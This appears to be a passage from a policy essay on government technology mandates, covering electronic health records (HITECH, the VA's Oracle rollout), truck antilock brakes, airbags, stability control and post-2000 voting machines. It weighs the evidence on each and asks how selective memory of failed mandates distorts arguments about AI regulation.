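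These results are encouraging, but VA has not waited for some of the evidence. The second wave, described in *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky* (Olsen, 2026), began about two months after Michigan, and the survey of users' satisfaction was still incomplete in November. As of August, VA had no plans for an independent assessment of the system in real use, which GAO had recommended in 2023. By November, VA still had 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations to finish carrying out, down from 16 a year earlier. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems.

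### Money, deadlines and weak tests

HITECH's payments, deadlines and certification applied to the same doctors and hospitals over the same few years, and none of them applied to the ineligible hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison therefore measures their combined effect. It is good evidence that together they sped up adoption, but it cannot show whether the same payments with later deadlines would have worked as well.

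HITECH also cannot explain all the failures. Pittsburgh had its problems about six years before the act, and VA was not eligible for the incentive payments. In both cases, staff had not thoroughly tested the system in their own wards, and VA managers also expanded theirs before they had fixed a known fault.

The link between weak certification and bad products is more direct. If the allegations against eClinicalWorks were true, a stricter test would have caught the missing drug database regardless of how much the government was paying. The payments still contributed, because they made certification valuable enough to give vendors a reason to cheat.

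The evidence against the deadlines is weaker. *Factors Associated With Adoption of Health Information Technology* (Kruse, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014) observes that the government's criteria had dominated hospitals' technology strategy since 2009, and that organisations struggled to meet them in time to avoid penalties. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* argues that hospitals bought systems before vendors had fixed well-known flaws, such as excessive alerts. Both accounts are plausible, since a doctor who waited from 2012 to 2014 for a better product gave up $20,000. But no study compares error rates at hospitals that rushed to meet a deadline and at similar hospitals that had more time.

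Adler-Milstein, who thinks the payments worked, conceded in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) that they might not yet feel like money well spent, but she expected that they would in another decade. The studies of errors partly support her. Congress could have kept the payments the same size but made the last instalment depend on the results of the simulated orders. Hospitals would then have had a reason to find the gaps in their systems, and the government would have had a yearly record of the gaps that remained.

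## Mandates for truck brakes, airbags and voting machines

The US government has recorded every fatal road crash since 1975, so researchers can measure a vehicle mandate's effect on deaths more directly than they could for electronic health records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, issued three such mandates. They covered brakes on heavy trucks, airbags, and electronic stability control, which helps drivers out of a skid. A fourth mandate, the Help America Vote Act of 2002, made states replace or add voting machines. Unlike the Pentagon's early goals for unmanned aircraft, all four had legal force, and a manufacturer or state could not opt out of them just by giving reasons.

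| | Truck brakes | Airbags | Voting machines | Stability control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people know before the rule? | The brakes worked on some trucks, but makers had reported failures | Airbags could protect adults, but laboratory tests had shown a danger to children | Punch cards lost votes, but few people had studied the security of the alternatives | Cars that already had it crashed much less often |
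| What testing did the rule require? | Emergency stops on a test track | Crashes at 30 mph with adult dummies | Laboratory checks, which vendors paid for | A sharp steering manoeuvre, plus a list of components |
| How fast did use grow? | All new trucks from March 1975 | Over half of new cars by 1992, all by the 1998 models | Most states had to finish by 2006 | 29% of 2006 models, nearly all 2012 models |
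| How did faults come to light? | Truck fleets checked their own vehicles | Government investigators examined individual deaths | Outside researchers and a disputed election exposed them | No comparable fault emerged |
| How hard was it to undo? | A court ended the key requirement after three years | Makers changed new cars quickly, but old ones stayed on the road | States had to buy equipment again | Nobody needed to |

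### Brakes that failed on the road

A truck driver who brakes too hard on a wet road can lock the wheels, making them slide instead of roll. The trailer may then swing towards the cab, which is called jackknifing. An antilock device is a small computer that senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake.

NHTSA's air brake standard required trucks to stop from 60 mph within a set distance, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking a wheel for more than a moment. It did not list antilock as a requirement. But many trucks needed much stronger front brakes to stop that quickly, and strong brakes lock wheels more easily, so most manufacturers told NHTSA that they would have to fit antilock. NHTSA denied that the standard required it. The Ninth Circuit sided with the manufacturers on this point in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), a federal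 appeal brought by truck makers and users.

Engineers had already used antilock brakes on some cars and aircraft, and some trucks met the standard easily. The serious problems began with mass production, which required one manufacturer to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. If the antilock device stopped working, the strong front brakes could pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife, so a new truck with a broken device might be more dangerous than an old truck without one.

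NHTSA began receiving complaints in early 1974, a year before the standard took effect for trucks. It replied that the antilock devices had covered millions of miles with few malfunctions, and that nobody had attributed a crash to them. But when Consolidated Freightways spot-checked its new trailers, 65% of the devices were faulty. In its own check, General Motors found that 59% were not working, and in March 1976 Consolidated found faults in 48% of trailers. Although these checks covered few vehicles and a broken device does not always cause a crash, the results are very hard to reconcile with NHTSA's reply.

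The lack of reported crashes had reassured NHTSA more than it should have. Manufacturers had to report safety defects, but truck users did not always tell manufacturers about them. Some drivers or fleet managers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly, and the judges heard that the bus company Greyhound had disconnected its antilock devices.

NHTSA had also done very little testing. Before the standard took effect, the agency's only reliability tests came from a research project that left out stops at higher speeds. It then tested three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. If one truck in five had a faulty device, a test of three would have a 51% chance of missing the problem. The faults also tended to appear with use, so a truck could pass when new and fail a few months later.

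The court agreed that trucks needed better brakes, but it struck down the required stopping distance from 60 mph, which had made antilock brakes necessary in practice. The judges placed the burden of justification on the agency that wanted to compel adoption. Before NHTSA could enforce such a requirement again, it would need convincing data from ordinary roads that trucks with antilock brakes were reliable and safe.

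The rest of the standard remained in force, as NHTSA's chief counsel told a trailer maker (Levin (1978), in *FMVSS Interpretation*). But the ruling stopped most American work on antilock brakes for trucks. According to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), one supplier made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and about 500 in 1984. European manufacturers kept improving the technology.

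Before trying again, NHTSA did the kind of study the court had wanted. It tracked 200 tractors and 50 semitrailers with antilock brakes, and 88 tractors and 35 semitrailers without them (Federal Register, 1998). Nineteen antilock components failed on the 200 tractors in two years. The second mandate, which began with tractors built from March 1997, did not require such strong front brakes, but it did require separate warning lamps for the tractor and the trailer.

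Antilock brakes were now reliable, but they prevented fewer crashes than NHTSA had expected. After reading reports of 177 German crashes, NHTSA's engineers had estimated that the brakes would prevent nearly 9% of crashes involving trucks with trailers. Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, put the actual reduction at 3%, and found a 2% fall in fatal crashes that could have been due to chance. Jackknifing fell sharply, by 67% on wet roads in Florida according to a petition summarised in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011). However, in fatal crashes on fast roads, trucks with antilock brakes rear-ended other vehicles more often.

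A 3% reduction is still worthwhile, because trucks with trailers had about 168,000 crashes in 1992 and antilock brakes on all of them would have prevented roughly 5,000. The first mandate's failure helped delay that benefit by nearly two decades, although the devices of 1978 would have prevented fewer crashes than those of 1997.

### The crash test that made airbags dangerous

An airbag has to inflate in less than 50 milliseconds, before the crash throws the driver forward. The force it needs depends partly on whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) explains how the required crash test determined that force. Manufacturers had to show that a car protected its front-seat dummies, both with and without belts, when it hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph. This was sensible in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15% of people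 wore belts. But an airbag that fills fast enough to stop a large unbelted man can kill anyone within two or three inches of it as it bursts out.

Children could slide dangerously close to an airbag when the driver braked, babies in rear-facing seats were always that close, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. Researchers had demonstrated the danger in laboratory simulations in 1972 and 1974. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, and one of these airbags killed an unbelted child who had slid forward during braking. Government analysts knew about the risk, but they expected airbags to do far more good than harm for almost every group except infants. The required test used adult dummies in normal seating positions, so an airbag that was dangerous to children could still pass.

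By the end of 1995, NHTSA's investigators had identified 30 people killed by airbags in crashes they should have survived. Ten years later the total was 264, made up of 24 infants in rear-facing seats, 142 other children, 85 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Yet by the end of 2004 airbags had saved an estimated 16,905 drivers and passengers aged 13 or over, more than 60 for each person they killed.

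That ratio is a strong argument for the mandate, but the harm fell mainly on a group that gained nothing from it. Among children who died in frontal crashes while sitting in front of an original airbag, the airbag caused about 42% of the deaths, compared with 0.3% for drivers. Airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about the age of ten. In 1996 NHTSA called this "a serious dilemma", as it estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives by then.

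In March 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a test that slowed the car more gradually. Most responded by removing some of the gas or propellant from their airbags, and by the start of the 1999 model year manufacturers used the new test for about 99% of new models. On average, the peak pressure fell by 13%, and the pressure in drivers' airbags rose 24% more slowly.

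Kahane found that the new airbag designs killed children in low-speed crashes at a rate 83% lower than the old ones, and that children's total risk of death in frontal crashes was 45% lower. The campaign to move children to the back seat can't explain these differences, because he compared the designs over the same calendar years. NHTSA had feared that up to 16% more unbelted adults might die, but drivers' overall risk did not change, give or take about 5%. The original test therefore seems to have required force that did adults little or no good.

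The airbag fault took years to recognise because it killed a few dozen people among thousands of crash deaths. NHTSA found it by investigating individual crashes. A count of all driver deaths would never have shown it. Changing the test took about 17 months from the start of NHTSA's campaign in October 1995, but the change did not help people in older cars, where most of the later airbag deaths occurred.

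### What the delay to airbags cost

NHTSA first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969. A 1977 rule would have required it in all new cars by the 1984 model year, but the Reagan administration revoked the rule in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the revocation in 1983, partly because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone. The agency had to justify removing a mandate, just as the court in *Paccar* had required evidence for imposing one. A new rule phased in automatic protection between the 1987 and 1990 model years, finishing about six years later than the 1977 rule would have.

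Suppose that airbags in every car would save 2,000 lives a year. Each year of delay puts another year's production of cars on the road without airbags, and about 2,000 more people die before those cars wear out. Those six years of delay would lead to about 12,000 more deaths, compared with 264 deaths from the airbags themselves.

The true loss was probably smaller than 12,000 lives. The 1977 rule allowed automatic seat belts instead of airbags. Manufacturers planned to fit these belts in nearly all their cars, and many owners would have detached them. Earlier airbags would also have killed children, perhaps more each year than later airbags did, because fewer people wore belts then. But the loss would have to be below about 300 lives to be smaller than the number of people airbags killed.

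Forecasts from the time don't give a reliable figure either. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, a 1982 federal review, criticized analysts for often mentioning effects they could not easily value and then leaving them out of the total. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) checked the government's 1984 forecast against later crash data and found that the forecast's model no longer worked with the figures for 1997. Airbags were less cost-effective than the forecast implied, though Thompson and colleagues still judged them a reasonable investment.

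The delay also did little to make airbags safer. Politicians and courts spent much of it arguing over whether to have a rule, and NHTSA did not require tests with child dummies until its 2000 rule. A shorter delay that included such tests could have saved adults sooner and spared many of the children.

### New voting machines by 2006

The presidential election of 2000 was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida, where many voters had failed to punch a clean hole in their ballot cards. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act in October 2002. It authorised nearly $3.9 billion, including $325 million to replace punch-card and lever machines. States that took the replacement money had to finish the work by the 2004 election, or by 2006 if they got an extension. By 2006 every polling place also needed at least one machine that disabled voters could use on their own.

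Touch-screen machines were the obvious way to meet the act's rule for disabled voters, though the act did not require them, and many counties bought them for all voters. Many of these machines kept no paper record that a voter could check.

The money arrived before the new testing system was in place. The act created the Election Assistance Commission to oversee standards and laboratories, but the Senate did not confirm the first commissioners until December 2003, and their first guidelines took effect only in December 2007. Until then, private laboratories mostly tested machines against older voluntary standards. Vendors paid for the tests, and the laboratories kept the results confidential. In January 2007 The New York Times reported that the commission had refused interim approval to Ciber, a laboratory that had tested much of the country's voting software, because the company could not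 show that it had done all the required tests. Buyers could infer less from a laboratory's approval than they might have thought, as with the certificates for electronic health records.

A congressional election in Sarasota County, Florida, in November 2006 showed how hard it was to investigate a problem without paper records of the votes. About 18,000 ballots cast on the county's touch-screen machines, nearly 15%, recorded no vote for Congress, compared with about 2.5% of postal ballots. The Republican, Vern Buchanan, won the district by 369 votes. If about 15,000 of the missing votes were unintentional omissions, the Democrat, Christine Jennings, would have needed 51.3% of them to win, a smaller share than she received among the votes the county did count.

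GAO, the congressional auditor, later checked the software on a sample of the machines, tried 112 ways of casting a vote and deliberately miscalibrated two machines. It found no sign that the machines had lost votes. Most researchers blame the missing votes on the screen layout, which put the congressional race above a much longer and more prominent list of candidates for governor. A rehearsal with 100 ordinary voters would probably have produced about 15 missing votes instead of two or three. Paper ballots would have let officials look for votes that the machines had missed, though they might not have prevented a confusing layout.

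The federal act was only partly to blame for Sarasota. Florida had banned punch cards in 2001 and required its counties to replace them before the 2002 elections. The state reversed course in 2007 and required paper ballots for most voters from 2008.

California already had a presumption against adoption, since its law bars counties from using a voting system without the secretary of state's approval (California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*). But the state had approved its machines without finding their worst flaws. Debra Bowen, who took office as secretary of state in January 2007, hired University of California scientists to examine them again. Separate teams read the source code, studied earlier test reports, tried to break into the machines and checked whether disabled voters could use them (California Secretary of State).

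Bowen said in ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security* that the scientists could get past the physical and software defences of every system they tried to break into. Vendors and county officials objected that the scientists had the source code and far more time with the machines than an attacker would have in a real election. That is a fair point about the likelihood of an attack, and nobody showed that one had changed a result, but it does not excuse the earlier tests for missing weaknesses they were supposed to find. The review's own failings included missed deadlines and poor communication, according to *Questions persist about California vote system review* (Zambon, 2007).

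In August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from three vendors' systems, then approved them again with extra security conditions (ABC News, *E-Voting OK With New Security*). The conditions would generally limit touch-screens to one per polling place and require a full hand count of their paper records, according to Friedman's *Paper Ballots For California!*. The decision affected systems in 39 of California's 58 counties (Capitol Weekly, *Bowen fulfills promises, leads California*). At least two-thirds of the state's voters had already used paper in November 2006, Government Technology reports, so California could return to paper more easily than a state that had gone fully electronic.

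A fourth vendor, ES&S, did not submit its InkaVote Plus system in time for the review. The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that vendors would learn to avoid scrutiny if refusing to cooperate carried no penalty. Bowen then withdrew the system's approval completely. Separate reports on its source code and security came out in October, and she approved it with conditions in January 2008. This illustrates the information-forcing argument, because the vendor had to allow the tests to get back into the market.

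Other states moved back to paper more slowly. Christopher Krebs, who led the federal agency responsible for election security, put the share of votes with a paper record at about 82% in 2016 and 95% in 2020. By then, Congress had provided another $805 million for election security, and states spent some of it replacing paperless machines.

The act still did some good. The political scientist Charles Stewart estimated that better machines and procedures recovered about a million votes in 2004 that would have gone uncounted under the conditions of 2000. Scanned paper ballots could have provided much of that benefit and left a record that officials could recount.

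### A mandate based on crash records

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or slide straight ahead in a bend. BMW offered it on some 1998 models, and other manufacturers followed, at first mainly on expensive cars. By the time NHTSA issued its mandate in April 2007, 29% of 2006 models had it, and researchers could compare crashes in cars with and without it.

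These comparisons suggested that electronic stability control prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). The mandate, phased in between September 2008 and September 2011, required only what existing systems could already do. Unlike truck makers in the 1970s, manufacturers therefore did not have to invent a new design to meet a deadline.

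The required test was incomplete, however, because NHTSA had no practical way to test whether a system would stop a car from sliding straight on. The agency thought that developing one would take several more years and decided that too many people would die in the meantime, so it required the necessary components instead. This was a reasonable risk because manufacturers were already selling systems that worked and had little reason to make them worse.

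Later evidence supported the decision. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared the last model years of each vehicle without stability control with the first that had it. To allow for differences in how many were on the road, he also counted fatal crashes that stability control could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another driver hit a stationary car. Among cars, there were 1,437 of these crashes without stability control and 986 with it. A proportional drop in fatal rollovers would have been from 353 to about 242, but there were 98, about 60% fewer than expected.

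With stability control, all fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that involved pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 38% in cars and 56% in light trucks and vans, a category that includes sport utility vehicles. Some models may have changed in other ways at the same time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent effect. NHTSA estimates that stability control saved more than 4,100 lives from 2010 to 2014, when many older cars still lacked it.

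Most of the benefit of stability control would have come without the mandate. Manufacturers already planned to fit it in 71% of new vehicles by the 2011 model year. NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had it, and attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the mandate. Waiting another year to impose the mandate would have led to roughly that many more deaths.

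### Which mandates people remember

People who argue about AI rules can easily find a disastrous mandate to cite, because failures lead to court judgments, investigations and angry customers. The benefits of a successful mandate are easier to overlook because they show up in statistics. For example, few drivers know that stability control has saved them, since it often acts without their noticing.

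This can badly distort the record. Suppose a government issues 100 mandates, of which 90 work and ten fail. If historians write about eight of the failures but only nine of the successes, nearly half the cases in their books will be failures, although only a tenth of the mandates failed, and reading more of those books would not correct the error.

Vehicle standards as a whole look much better than their famous failures suggest. NHTSA estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths in the United States between 1968 and 2019. NHTSA wrote the standards, and its estimate is too high if it includes deaths prevented by equipment that manufacturers would have installed anyway. But even if the true number were a quarter of the estimate, the standards would have prevented about 215,000 deaths.

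Harm from delay is even harder to see, because nobody can identify the drivers who would have survived if airbags had arrived six years earlier, whereas NHTSA could name the children whom airbags had killed. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to prefer delay, even when more people die as a result.

Decisions not to impose a mandate can also be right without anyone noticing. Antilock brakes for cars had performed well on test tracks, but in 1996 NHTSA shelved the idea of requiring them. Allen reports that the brakes later turned out to have almost no net effect on fatal crashes, which fell by about 1% for cars and rose by about 1% for light trucks and vans. A mandate would have added cost for little or no reduction in deaths.

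NHTSA chose to mandate stability control because its crash records were already so good, so its success does not show how well a mandate would work for a technology with a weaker record. The four cases here also do not show how often mandates fail, because they are among the best documented rather than a random sample. Researchers could better estimate the failure rate by listing every mandate that an agency proposed in a given decade, including those it dropped, and following each technology for 20 years. Even the mandates that took effect would be hard to assess, because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, governments rarely go back to check their forecasts.
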